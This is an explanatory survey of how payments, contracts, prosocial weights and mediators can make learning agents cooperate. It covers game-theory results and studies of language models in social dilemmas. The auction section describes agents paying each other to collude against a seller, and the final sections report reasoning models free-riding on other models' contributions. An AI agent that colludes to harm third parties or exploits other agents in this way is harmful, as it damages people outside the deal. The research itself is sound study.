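Many companies let software that learns from experience make repeated decisions, such as bids for online advertising. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) examines whether the users of such software would want their agents to pay each other. Each user chooses a payment policy, which sets how much their agent pays every other agent after each combination of actions, up to a fixed cap. The policies stay the same while the agents play the game many times. The agents are no-regret learners, like those that the mediator of Zhang and colleagues steered with outside money, but here every payment comes out of a user's own earnings. The users care about their long-run average earnings.

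Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else makes any. They give a condition under which one user can profit by moving the agents to the outcome with the highest total payoff. If that outcome is already an equilibrium, some user can always profit this way, and the average cost per round shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the increase in total payoff has to exceed what the other users would have to receive to go along.

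At the depot, mutual cooperation raises the companies' total earnings by 4, from 2 to 6. The second company now earns 1 but could earn 4 by hoarding while the first cooperates, so it must gain 3 from cooperating. That leaves a gain of 1 for the first company, which pays the second 1 a week for cooperating and keeps 2, instead of the 1 it earned before.

However, the first company can do better. Suppose the cap on payments is 10. The first company promises to pay 10 whenever its own agent cooperates, and 1.01 whenever its agent hoards while the other cooperates:

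| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −7, 13 | −10, 14 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2.99, 1.01 | 1, 1 |

The first agent soon learns to hoard. The second then learns to cooperate, because 1.01 is slightly more than 1. The first company earns 2.99 and the second 1.01. Both are better off than without payments, though the second only barely. Their total is 4, when it could have been 6.

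This is the same one-sided purchase that upset cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model, but here it can last. In their model, the second company could cancel the promise of 10 and add a counteroffer. With a cap of 10, it can at most refund the promise and has nothing left for a counteroffer, so it has almost nothing to gain from a policy of its own. The reverse arrangement, in which the second company is the buyer, is also an equilibrium if negligible gains are ignored. For these particular payoffs, another such equilibrium has each company promise to pay slightly more than 1 if it hoards while the other cooperates, which leads to full cooperation. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how users would arrive at one equilibrium rather than another.

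In some dilemmas, neither player gains by making the first payment. If mutual cooperation earned each company only 1.2 and a lone hoarder 1.9, a company that paid the other to cooperate while it kept hoarding would be left with 0.9. If it paid for mutual cooperation instead, it would be left with 0.5. Both are less than the 1 it gets by doing nothing. Neither company will therefore reach mutual cooperation by paying alone, though a contract signed by both could still bring each of them 1.2.

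With only two users, neither is worse off in any equilibrium of the payment policies than it would be without payments, because a user who was losing could return the other's payments and stop making its own. With more than two, a user can end up worse off, because it cannot cancel payments between the others, even when those payments harm it. Even with two users, the payments may harm someone who neither makes nor receives them.

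Kolumbus and colleagues show this with auctions, where the bidders' dilemma is that competition drives up the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder who values the item most can promise the others a tiny sum for bidding zero. It can also promise them a very large sum if it bids anything other than its true value, so they know they cannot win at a profit. They learn to bid zero, and the seller's revenue falls to zero.

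First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, are less extreme. Suppose one bidder values each item at $100 and another at $50. Without payments between bidders, many common learning algorithms settle at a price of about $50, so the first bidder earns $50 per item and the second earns nothing. If only the first bidder offers payments, its best policy is to pay the second $25 whenever the second bids zero. Both bidders then gain at the seller's expense. The first earns $56.25 per item on average and the second earns $25, while the seller's revenue falls to about $10 by the paper's formulas. The three together also lose about $9 per item, because the second bidder sometimes wins an item that the first values more.

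### Contracts for reinforcement learners

In that model, users write the payment policies, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues let the agents themselves learn which contracts to propose and accept. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Earlier researchers had let such agents give each other part of their reward during play, a technique called gifting. A gift that nobody has promised in advance reduces the giver's own reward and leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. A contract can change the equilibria because it commits the agents before they act.

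One agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers between agents, and each of the others can accept or reject it. If all accept, the transfers apply for the rest of the game; otherwise the game continues unchanged. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can observe the full situation and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would gain by changing its plans at any point in the game, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

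The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. At the depot, the first agent can propose a contract that makes cooperation dominant and charges the second company a signing fee. The second company earns 1 if its agent refuses and 3 before the fee if it accepts, so the fee can be as high as 2. At that fee, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 1. The first cannot get more, because the total is at most 6 and the second will not accept less than 1. A contract that led to a smaller total would leave less for the proposer, so the proposer chooses an efficient one. At a fee of exactly 2, the second agent is indifferent and might refuse, but the first could make accepting strictly better by lowering the fee by a cent.

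The result avoids Jackson and Wilkie's problem because only one agent makes an offer, but that agent keeps the whole gain. If two agents can make proposals at different times, the outcome may again be inefficient, because an agent may use an early contract to improve what it will get if it rejects a later one. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want a fairer division should limit the size of the transfers, though this may reduce the total payoff.

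They tested the idea with groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments:

| Environment | Dilemma | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting is dominant | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Each unit invested returns 1.2 units, shared by all | Agents pay for what they fail to invest |
| Harvest | Eating apples where few are left slows regrowth | An agent that does so pays the others |
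| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which brings no reward | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance at a merge | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead of it pay |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest total for all three group sizes, while agents trained separately and agents that could make gifts settled near mutual defection. Standard training was less reliable in Harvest and in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't judge a contract until it has learned how everyone will behave under it, and standard training tended to settle on poor contracts too early. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts, then had them learn which ones to propose and accept. Agents trained this way did about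 as well as, and often better than, a single program that controlled all of them, except in the public goods game. A single controller has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with group size. Two agents in Harvest did best with separate training and no contracts, but they had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

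These experiments show that simple learning agents can find useful contracts when people have already decided what the contracts should cover. The researchers specified that removing waste would earn a payment in Cleanup and that an apple with fewer than four neighbours would count as scarce in Harvest. The agents mainly had to learn how large a payment to propose and whether to accept it. The second stage of the improved method also counted the acceptance decisions of only two randomly chosen agents at a time, even in groups of eight, which makes agreement easier than under the theorem, where everybody must accept. Agents could not break a contract because the software changed the rewards automatically.

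Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) later proposed a simpler kind of agreement, in which agents permanently exchange fixed shares of their rewards. They argue that paying for individual actions is burdensome when an agent has to specify a transfer for every situation that might arise. Other work, such as the CoopEval benchmark, uses language models instead of small networks trained on a single game. Language models can read a contract before deciding whether to sign it.

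## How much must an agent care about the others?

The delivery companies could also keep the monetary payoffs the same and change what their agents want. If both agents maximise the two firms' combined earnings, cooperating is dominant. In the depot case, though, an agent can care mostly about its own company and still prefer to cooperate.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern for the others is enough. They add a multiple α of social welfare to each player's payoff, so that player i tries to maximise

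pᵢ(s) + α · SW(s),

where pᵢ(s) is the player's own payoff in outcome s and SW(s) is the sum of everybody's payoffs. The multiple α is the *prosocial weight*. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound of such weights, because a few contrived games have no smallest one.)

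When both agents at the depot cooperate, each scores 3 + 6α. If one hoards instead, it scores 4 + 4α, because its company earns 4 but the total falls from 6 to 4. Cooperating is at least as good when α is at least 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

The same calculation works for any game. A player has no reason to leave the best outcome s for another outcome s′ if

α ≥ [pᵢ(s′) − pᵢ(s)] / [SW(s) − SW(s′)].

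The numerator is what the player gains by deviating, and the denominator is how much the deviation reduces welfare. At the depot, a hoarder gains 1 and reduces welfare by 2. The selfishness level is the largest such ratio over all players and all profitable deviations. If several outcomes tie for the highest welfare, Apt and Schäfer use the one whose largest ratio is smallest. They exclude any outcome from which a player could gain by switching to another tied outcome, because that switch leaves welfare unchanged and so no weight deters it.

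A stronger temptation raises the required weight because a lone hoarder gains more and destroys less. If it earned 4.5, it would gain 1.5 and destroy 1.5, so the weight would have to be 1. If it earned 5.5, it would gain 2.5 and destroy 0.5, so the weight would have to be 5. What the companies earn when both hoard doesn't affect the calculation. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can have any selfishness level together with any ratio between the best welfare and the equilibrium welfare, so a ruinous dilemma may need a smaller weight than a mild one. Doubling all the stakes also leaves the selfishness level unchanged, but it doubles the bonus that an outsider would have to pay.

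Social welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so adding it with a weight of 1/2 gives the agent a total payoff of 1.5 times its own company's earnings plus 0.5 times the other's. The agent therefore values a dollar to the other company at a third of a dollar to its own. Hoarding brings its company 1 and costs the other 3, so a third is the break-even point.

### Swapping shares of earnings

Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best. Dividing 1.5 and 0.5 by 2 gives 3/4 and 1/4, so an agent with a prosocial weight of 1/2 makes the same choices as one whose company keeps three quarters of its own earnings and receives a quarter of the other's. This is the fixed exchange of shares that Willis and colleagues proposed as a contract. At the depot it produces these payoffs:

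| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating and hoarding now give an agent the same payoff, whatever the other agent does. If the companies swap slightly more than a quarter, cooperating becomes strictly dominant. Willis and colleagues use the term *self-interest level* for the largest share that players can keep while resolving the dilemma in this way. Here it is 3/4.

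The two methods have the same effect on the agents but not on the companies. Under the contract, a company that cooperates with a hoarder ends up with 1, because it receives a quarter of the hoarder's 4. If the companies change only their agents' objectives, the exploited company still gets 0. Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level doesn't specify where the extra reward would come from. For an AI agent, the extra reward can be a number in the training objective. But that number doesn't compensate anybody, and a developer might not choose such a weight even if it would work.

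### Larger groups

An outsider who pays for cooperation among ten companies has to pay ten bonuses. The weight an agent must put on the others' payoffs may rise or fall as the group grows, depending on how far the harm from one defector spreads.

Apt and Schäfer consider a prisoner's dilemma for n players in which each cooperator gives up c to give b to every other player. Its selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). The depot game has this form, with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a constant 1 that doesn't affect the selfishness level. With ten companies, a hoarder still gains 1 but now takes 3 from each of nine others, so the total payoff falls by 26. A weight of 1/26 is enough to deter it.

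In their public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by m and divides the result equally among all n players. If m is less than n, a contributor gets back less than a dollar for each dollar contributed, and the selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). If m is 1.5, for example, a player who withholds a dollar lowers total welfare by 50 cents, whatever the group's size. The player saves 25 cents by withholding it in a group of two and 85 cents in a group of ten, because less of each dollar comes back to the contributor in a larger group. The selfishness level therefore rises from 0.5 to 1.7.

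Willis and colleagues also study a game that lies between these two, in which each cooperator creates a benefit of 3 that the other players divide among themselves. The gain from defecting and the total harm then stay the same however many players there are, and so does the weight:

| Players | Each cooperator gives 3 to every other player | Each cooperator gives 3 to the others in total | Public goods, m = 1.5 |
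|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 1.97 |

The share of its earnings that a company can keep can make the requirement look much more demanding than the weight does. In the middle game, two companies can each keep three quarters of their earnings, but ten can each keep only one quarter. In both cases, each company values a dollar to another company at a third of a dollar of its own, but with ten companies it has to give shares to nine others instead of one.

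A more selective contract can avoid much of this. Suppose ten companies form a ring in which each company's restraint benefits only the next one along. If they exchange equal shares with everyone, each can again keep only a quarter. If each instead gives a share only to the company whose restraint it depends on, each can keep three quarters, however large the ring. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The computing time roughly triples with each added player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop. The method doesn't help where everyone affects everyone else equally.

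### When no finite weight is enough

The selfishness level is infinite for some familiar games. One is Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, in which each player takes a fraction of a shared resource. The value of each unit taken falls as total use rises, so a player who takes x when total use is t gets x(1 − t), or nothing if t exceeds 1. Welfare is t(1 − t), which is highest when the players take half the resource in total.

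Suppose two players each take a quarter of the resource, and then one of them increases its share to a quarter plus ε. That player gains ε/4 − ε², and welfare falls by ε². The ratio of gain to loss is 1/(4ε) − 1, which is 24 for an extra hundredth of the resource and 249 for an extra thousandth. The ratio grows as the step shrinks because welfare is nearly flat around its peak. So if a player puts any finite weight on welfare, some small step is still worth taking.

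Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, has the same structure. The firms' joint profit is flat at its peak, but each firm gains by producing slightly more. Welfare here counts only the firms' profits, so the outcome that maximizes it is the one a cartel would choose. When two firms compete on price instead, a firm that undercuts the other by a cent wins the whole market and barely changes joint profit, so the level is again infinite.

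Even in a game with an infinite selfishness level, concern for others can bring players close to the best outcome. If that is good enough, Apt and Schäfer are too pessimistic in interpreting an infinite level to mean that such concern cannot achieve cooperation. With ten selfish players, the commons game has an equilibrium in which they take ten elevenths of the resource and get only 33% of the highest possible welfare. With a prosocial weight of 1/2 they get 82%, and with a weight of 1 they get 92%. The players never quite reach the optimum, but weights no larger than those that resolve an ordinary prisoner's dilemma remove most of the loss.

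### An equilibrium that the agents may not reach

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, two agents nearly share a common goal, but the one with the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. The agents therefore undercut each other until both reach a quality of zero.

A prosocial weight can prevent the first step down. When both agents choose 7, their scores total 18. An agent that drops to 6 raises its own score from 9 to 10 but cuts the other's to 6, so it gains 1 and lowers the total by 2. Dropping below 6 brings no gain. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2, the same as at the depot. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the Traveler's Dilemma, as this type of game is known, also gives 1/2.

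A longer scale would leave the required weight at 1/2, but a finer scale would raise it. If agents could lower quality in steps of a tenth, undercutting by one step would gain an agent 1.9 and cause a common loss of only 0.2, so the weight would have to be 9.5. How closely an agent's score follows the common goal overall is a poor predictor of its behaviour, because the agent compares its own gain with the common loss from a single step.

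Even the right weight doesn't get rid of the bad outcome. When both agents choose 0, each scores 2. If one agent raises its quality alone, it scores 0, the other scores 4, and the service stays at zero. The total is 4 either way, so no weight on the total gives the agent a reason to raise its quality, and at any finite weight it has a reason not to, because it would lose 2 points. With a weight of 1/2 or more, every pair of equal qualities is an equilibrium, so the game has eight of them, from the worst to the best. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own score converge to zero in the original game. If the developers add the prosocial weight after that, neither agent can improve its score by changing its quality alone.

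The selfishness level alone therefore does not predict what agents will do, since it requires only one equilibrium to be optimal. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal but found that this often makes the level infinite. In their simplest example, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B remains an equilibrium at any weight, because switching alone helps neither player.

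The stag hunt has the same difficulty. Its selfishness level is zero, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. But if both hunters take hares, they get 6 in total, and if one switches to stag alone, the total falls to 3. A hunter who cares about the total therefore has even more reason not to switch alone. A prosocial weight can still make stag a better bet when a hunter is unsure what the partner will do. With a weight of 1, the required confidence that the partner will hunt stag falls from 75% to 50%, and it approaches 37.5% as the weight grows.

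A designer who also controls some money could combine the two methods. Once a prosocial weight has made top quality an equilibrium, Monderer and Tennenholtz's result implies that the designer can make it the only reasonable outcome by promising payments without ever having to make them. The agents would have to count the promised payments in their objectives.

### Thresholds for dominance

Willis and colleagues avoid the problem of several equilibria by calling a dilemma resolved only if cooperating is a dominant strategy, so that no agent has to guess what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this stricter standard doesn't require players to give up any more of their payoffs, and they can keep 3/4. In the game of Chicken, two players get 3 each if both yield and 0 each if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Here players can keep 2/3 of their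 payoffs, which corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1.

Agents can also keep 2/3 of their own payoffs in a stag hunt where two hare hunters get only 1 each. That game's selfishness level is zero, but agents must give up the other third to rule out the bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt where a hare hunter always gets 3, no exchange of shares makes hunting stag dominant. Willis and colleagues would not call that game a social dilemma, because they require cooperation to raise the total payoff whatever the others do.

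Sometimes the best outcome requires different players to do different things. In one three-player game, total payoffs are highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps three fifths of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the other two, all three versions of this outcome are equilibria, but the players still have no way to determine which of them should defect. An unequal exchange can make one version dominant, but each player can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward, and the players must agree beforehand on who defects.

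### Finding the threshold by training

These calculations require a payoff table, which is rarely available when agents make hundreds of decisions in a changing environment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the threshold by training agents. They used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-agent versions of the apple-eating and river-cleaning dilemmas in which Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts. In Commons Harvest, apples never grow back once a patch is empty. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that feed the eater and mushrooms that feed others.

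The researchers first trained each agent on its own reward, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, two to four agents shared the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. They then let the agents exchange rewards and increased the amount exchanged in stages, training for 18 million steps at each stage. They looked for the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep without making the total reward statistically worse than the best they observed. They started with selfish agents because if agents that have settled into overharvesting still learn to cooperate, overharvesting is probably no longer stable.

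In Commons Harvest, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%, so the threshold lies between the two. In Clean Up it lies between 25% and 29%. At the levels that worked, each agent gave up more than 70% of its reward, but divided that amount among six others. It therefore valued an apple eaten by another agent at two fifths of its own in Commons Harvest and at half of its own in Clean Up. These values correspond to prosocial weights of about 0.67 and 1, compared with 0.5 at the depot.

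These are rough estimates, based on five training runs per environment and a single learning algorithm. The boundary in Clean Up is especially uncertain, because the average total at 29% was only about a tenth below the best. The best total isn't necessarily the highest possible, since seven cooperating agents in Commons Harvest collected less than a single agent could collect alone. Agents that had never met others before also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated threshold, though more slowly. The published thresholds therefore describe the change needed for agents to unlearn uncooperative behavior, and a smaller change may be enough to keep them from learning it.

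In recordings of Clean Up made before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to eat. After the exchange, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' apples. This division of labour is efficient if the shares are real payments, but the cleaner's developer gets nothing if they exist only in the agents' objectives.

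In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards did not raise the agents' total reward. When Willis and colleagues mixed more and less cooperative agents, they found that the total was highest with one defector among the five, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that feed everyone made more of them grow, which benefited even a selfish agent. Agents trained from the start in the full group had not learned this. Their low rewards came from that failure to learn, though they looked like the result of a conflict of interest. A prosocial weight does not correct a failure to learn.

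### When caring more makes things worse

A prosocial weight can be too small to help, and work on *congestion games* shows that it can also make outcomes worse. In these games, players choose among roads, machines or other facilities, and the cost of using a facility rises with the number of users. Selfish players may crowd the same facilities. A common measure of the resulting inefficiency is the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

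Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, worked out how the price of anarchy changes when all players are equally altruistic and costs rise linearly with use. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate the result for players who minimise (1 − λ) times their own cost plus λ times the total cost. The highest possible price of anarchy is then (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), which is 2.5 for selfish players (λ = 0) and 3 for players who care only about the total (λ = 1). A prosocial weight of 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1/3 and gives about 2.71.

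The reason is that an altruist will stay in a bad position if leaving would hurt others. This makes more outcomes stable, including some very bad ones. Suppose two vans can each use either of two roads. A road takes 60 minutes if one van uses it and 120 minutes for each van if both do. The south road leads straight to van 1's destination and the north road straight to van 2's, but each van is on the wrong road, which adds a detour of 75 minutes. Each trip therefore takes 135 minutes, but would take only 60 if the vans swapped roads.

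If van 1's agent is selfish, it moves to the south road, where it shares with van 2 but saves 15 minutes. Van 2 now needs 195 minutes, so its agent moves to the north road. Both trips then take 60 minutes. But if van 1's agent has a prosocial weight of 1/2, it stays where it is, because moving would save it 15 minutes but delay van 2 by 60, raising the total by 45. Van 2's agent stays for the same reason. Each agent is right about the immediate effect of its own move, but neither considers that the other would then move too. The selfish agents reach the best outcome here because they are willing to delay the other van temporarily.

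Altruism doesn't make every equilibrium worse. The good arrangement is stable for both kinds of agents. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games, the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + λ) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism, λ, rises from 0 to 1. In the simpler case where every player picks one facility from the same list, such as a machine to run one of several identical jobs, the limit for even the worst equilibrium falls from 4/3 to 1. These figures are limits over whole classes of games, so a particular network may do much better. They show only that a designer cannot assume more altruism is better without checking the game.

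Adding altruistic agents to a selfish population can make outcomes worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic with very many small users, some fully altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest selfish, such as human commuters. For the class of road networks he examines, the worst-case harm from adding altruists is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches zero or one. This worst-case harm is also larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic.

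A hypothetical bridge shows how this can happen. Its crossing time is proportional to traffic and reaches 60 minutes with 1,000 cars. A thousand robotaxis can take the bridge or a 90-minute road, and a thousand commuters can take the bridge or a different road that always takes 60 minutes. If everyone is selfish, the taxis take the bridge, the commuters take their own road, and the average trip lasts 60 minutes.

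Now suppose the taxis minimise total travel time. Each taxi on the full bridge adds 120 minutes to the total, 60 for its own trip and 60 spread across the others' trips, so it switches to the road, where it adds only 90. But as the taxis leave, commuters take their places until the crossing again lasts 60 minutes. The commuters are no better off, the taxis lose half an hour each, and the average trip rises to 75 minutes. If the commuters were altruistic too, they would leave the bridge to the taxis, 750 taxis would use it, and the average would fall to about 58 minutes. A weight on others' travel time that helps when everyone adopts it can therefore leave the group worse off when only one fleet does.

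## How do trained agents respond when payoffs are changed?

Even when new payoffs make cooperation an equilibrium, trained agents may never reach it, as in the quality game. The effect of new payoffs therefore depends on how an agent chooses. A reinforcement learner has to discover them by trial and error, whereas a language model reads a description of the situation, including any payments on offer, and writes its choice.

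### A planner that learns what to pay

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a third program, a planner, to games between two learning agents. The planner observes the agents' actions and can raise or lower each agent's reward by up to 3 points. It is designed to maximize the total reward from the original game. Each agent has a single adjustable number, θ, which sets its probability of cooperating. After every round, the agent moves θ slightly in the direction that raises its own reward.

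The planner can't easily learn by the same method, because its payments have no direct effect on the total it is trying to raise. They only influence how the agents adjust for the next round. The planner therefore looks one adjustment ahead:

V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ · ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V/∂θ₂

V is the total reward from the original game, and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the agents' next adjustments. The payments affect only these adjustments. The planner changes its payments so that each agent moves further in the direction that raises V.

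Suppose the planner at the depot controls only a bonus for cooperating. A larger bonus pushes each agent's next adjustment towards cooperation, and each agent that switches from hoarding to cooperating adds 2 to the companies' total, so the planner raises the bonus. But an agent that almost never cooperates changes its odds of cooperating very slowly, so the planner learns little from it. When both agents cooperate 1% of the time, the planner's learning signal is about 360 times weaker than when both cooperate a quarter of the time. A planner introduced after the agents have learned to hoard may therefore take a long time to get them to cooperate.

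Baumann and colleagues started both agents at a quarter and ran 4,000 rounds of three games. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the depot. The other two games also pay 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the lone cooperator 2. In the stag hunt, they get 2 and 0. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate at the end, averaged over ten runs:

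| | Without a planner | With a planner | 4,000 rounds after the planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game. It collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there either, so cooperation might have fallen further with more rounds.

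The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Because its objective included a small penalty for intervening, it learned to punish the occasional defection instead once the agents usually cooperated. The total rewards and punishments it handed out then shrank towards zero. The planner still had to stay in place, because the agents defected again without the threat of punishment.

In another test, the planner could only move reward from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation then fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt, where the spread of results suggests that about seven of the ten runs succeeded and three failed. Transfers could have made cooperation dominant in the stag hunt, but the planner did not always find suitable ones. Moving 1.5 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would have been enough. An agent facing a defector would then get 1.5 by cooperating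 and 1 by defecting, while an agent facing a cooperator would get 3 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. This counts against Baumann and colleagues' suggestion that the stag hunt calls for making mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, which redistribution cannot do.

It also did worse when it had to estimate the effects of its payments from observed play instead of calculating them exactly. Mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, even though the average payments were more than four times as large. An outsider dealing with other companies' agents would have to rely on such estimates, and those agents would have far more than one adjustable number. This early experiment shows that a program can learn useful incentives for very simple learners, including a group of ten in a larger prisoner's dilemma, but it provides little evidence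 of how well the method would work on complex agents.

Yang et al. (2020) gave the players themselves a similar ability in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Each agent learns which rewards to give the others by anticipating how those rewards will change the way the others next adjust their behavior, and how that will affect its own reward.

### Steering learners without knowing how they learn

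Zhang and colleagues' mediator requires only a description of the game and a limit on each learner's regret, meaning the learner's shortfall from the best single strategy, and not information about how the agents adjust. Without a mediator, typical learners in their version of the stag hunt reach the better equilibrium only if they start close to it.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator pays an agent that plays the target action a small bonus α, plus compensation of 1 if another agent departs from the target. Playing the target action is then better by at least α, whatever the others do.

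A larger bonus makes learners depart from the target less often, but the mediator has to pay it. Suppose each of two learners has an average regret of 0.01 per round. With a bonus of α, every departure adds at least α to a learner's regret, so it can depart in at most 0.01/α of the rounds. A bonus of 0.5 limits departures to 2% of rounds but costs the mediator about 0.5 per learner per round. A bonus of 0.02 is cheaper but allows departures in half the rounds, and the mediator may have to compensate the other learner each time one departs. The best compromise is 0.1, the square root of the regret, which limits departures to 10% of rounds and payments to 0.2 per learner per round.

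Because of this square root, the average payment falls only in proportion to T^(−1/4) when average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for many learning algorithms. A fixed total budget fails because such learners' total regret can grow without limit, so they could eventually ignore any fixed sum and still count as no-regret learners.

All this applies when the target is already an equilibrium. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, study a mediator that wants two investors to choose a particular pair of actions, whether or not the pair is an equilibrium. Only the mediator knows whether conditions are good or bad, and it can send the investors signals. For some targets, signals combined with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero are not enough, and the mediator has to pay at least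 a constant amount per round. Mutual cooperation at the depot is also such a target. Signals sent before play begins can still speed up learning.

More recent methods do not assume that the mediator knows the game. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, the payer starts without knowing the agents' payoffs. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends steering to very large populations whose rewards are unknown at first. The mediator has to pay for exploration as well as for the desired behaviour, but its cost per round approaches that of a scheme that keeps the target stable as an equilibrium. It must still make any lasting payments that this stability requires.

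These guarantees depend on agents that keep learning from their rewards. A language model's parameters usually don't change between deals. The model may respond to a new payment immediately because it can read the terms, or it may misunderstand them and repeat the mistake in every deal.

### Models that reason cooperate less

Some language models cooperate where a self-interested player would not, even before anyone changes the payoffs. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player could keep its points or contribute them to a fund, which doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all four. A contributor therefore got back half a point for each point it gave. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials.

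When the researchers made GPT-4o work through 15 intermediate steps first, it contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced contributions by more than half. The extra steps went beyond arithmetic. In one five-step trial, the model's own list ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, so it may have cooperated less partly because the list had introduced a more selfish goal.

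Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials, with the ordinary model first:

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
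| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but how much less depended heavily on the developer. Claude still cooperated almost all the time with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without it, so reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model cooperates.

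The researchers also formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate began at about 58% and ended below 50%. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games.

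These results count against the hope that more capable models will cooperate on their own, but they are less discouraging if someone can change the payoffs. If a model defects because it has worked out that defection brings a higher payoff, it should cooperate when cooperation brings the higher payoff.

### Contracts and other mechanisms for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this with *CoopEval*, a benchmark that gives the same language models the same dilemmas under different mechanisms. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every possible combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

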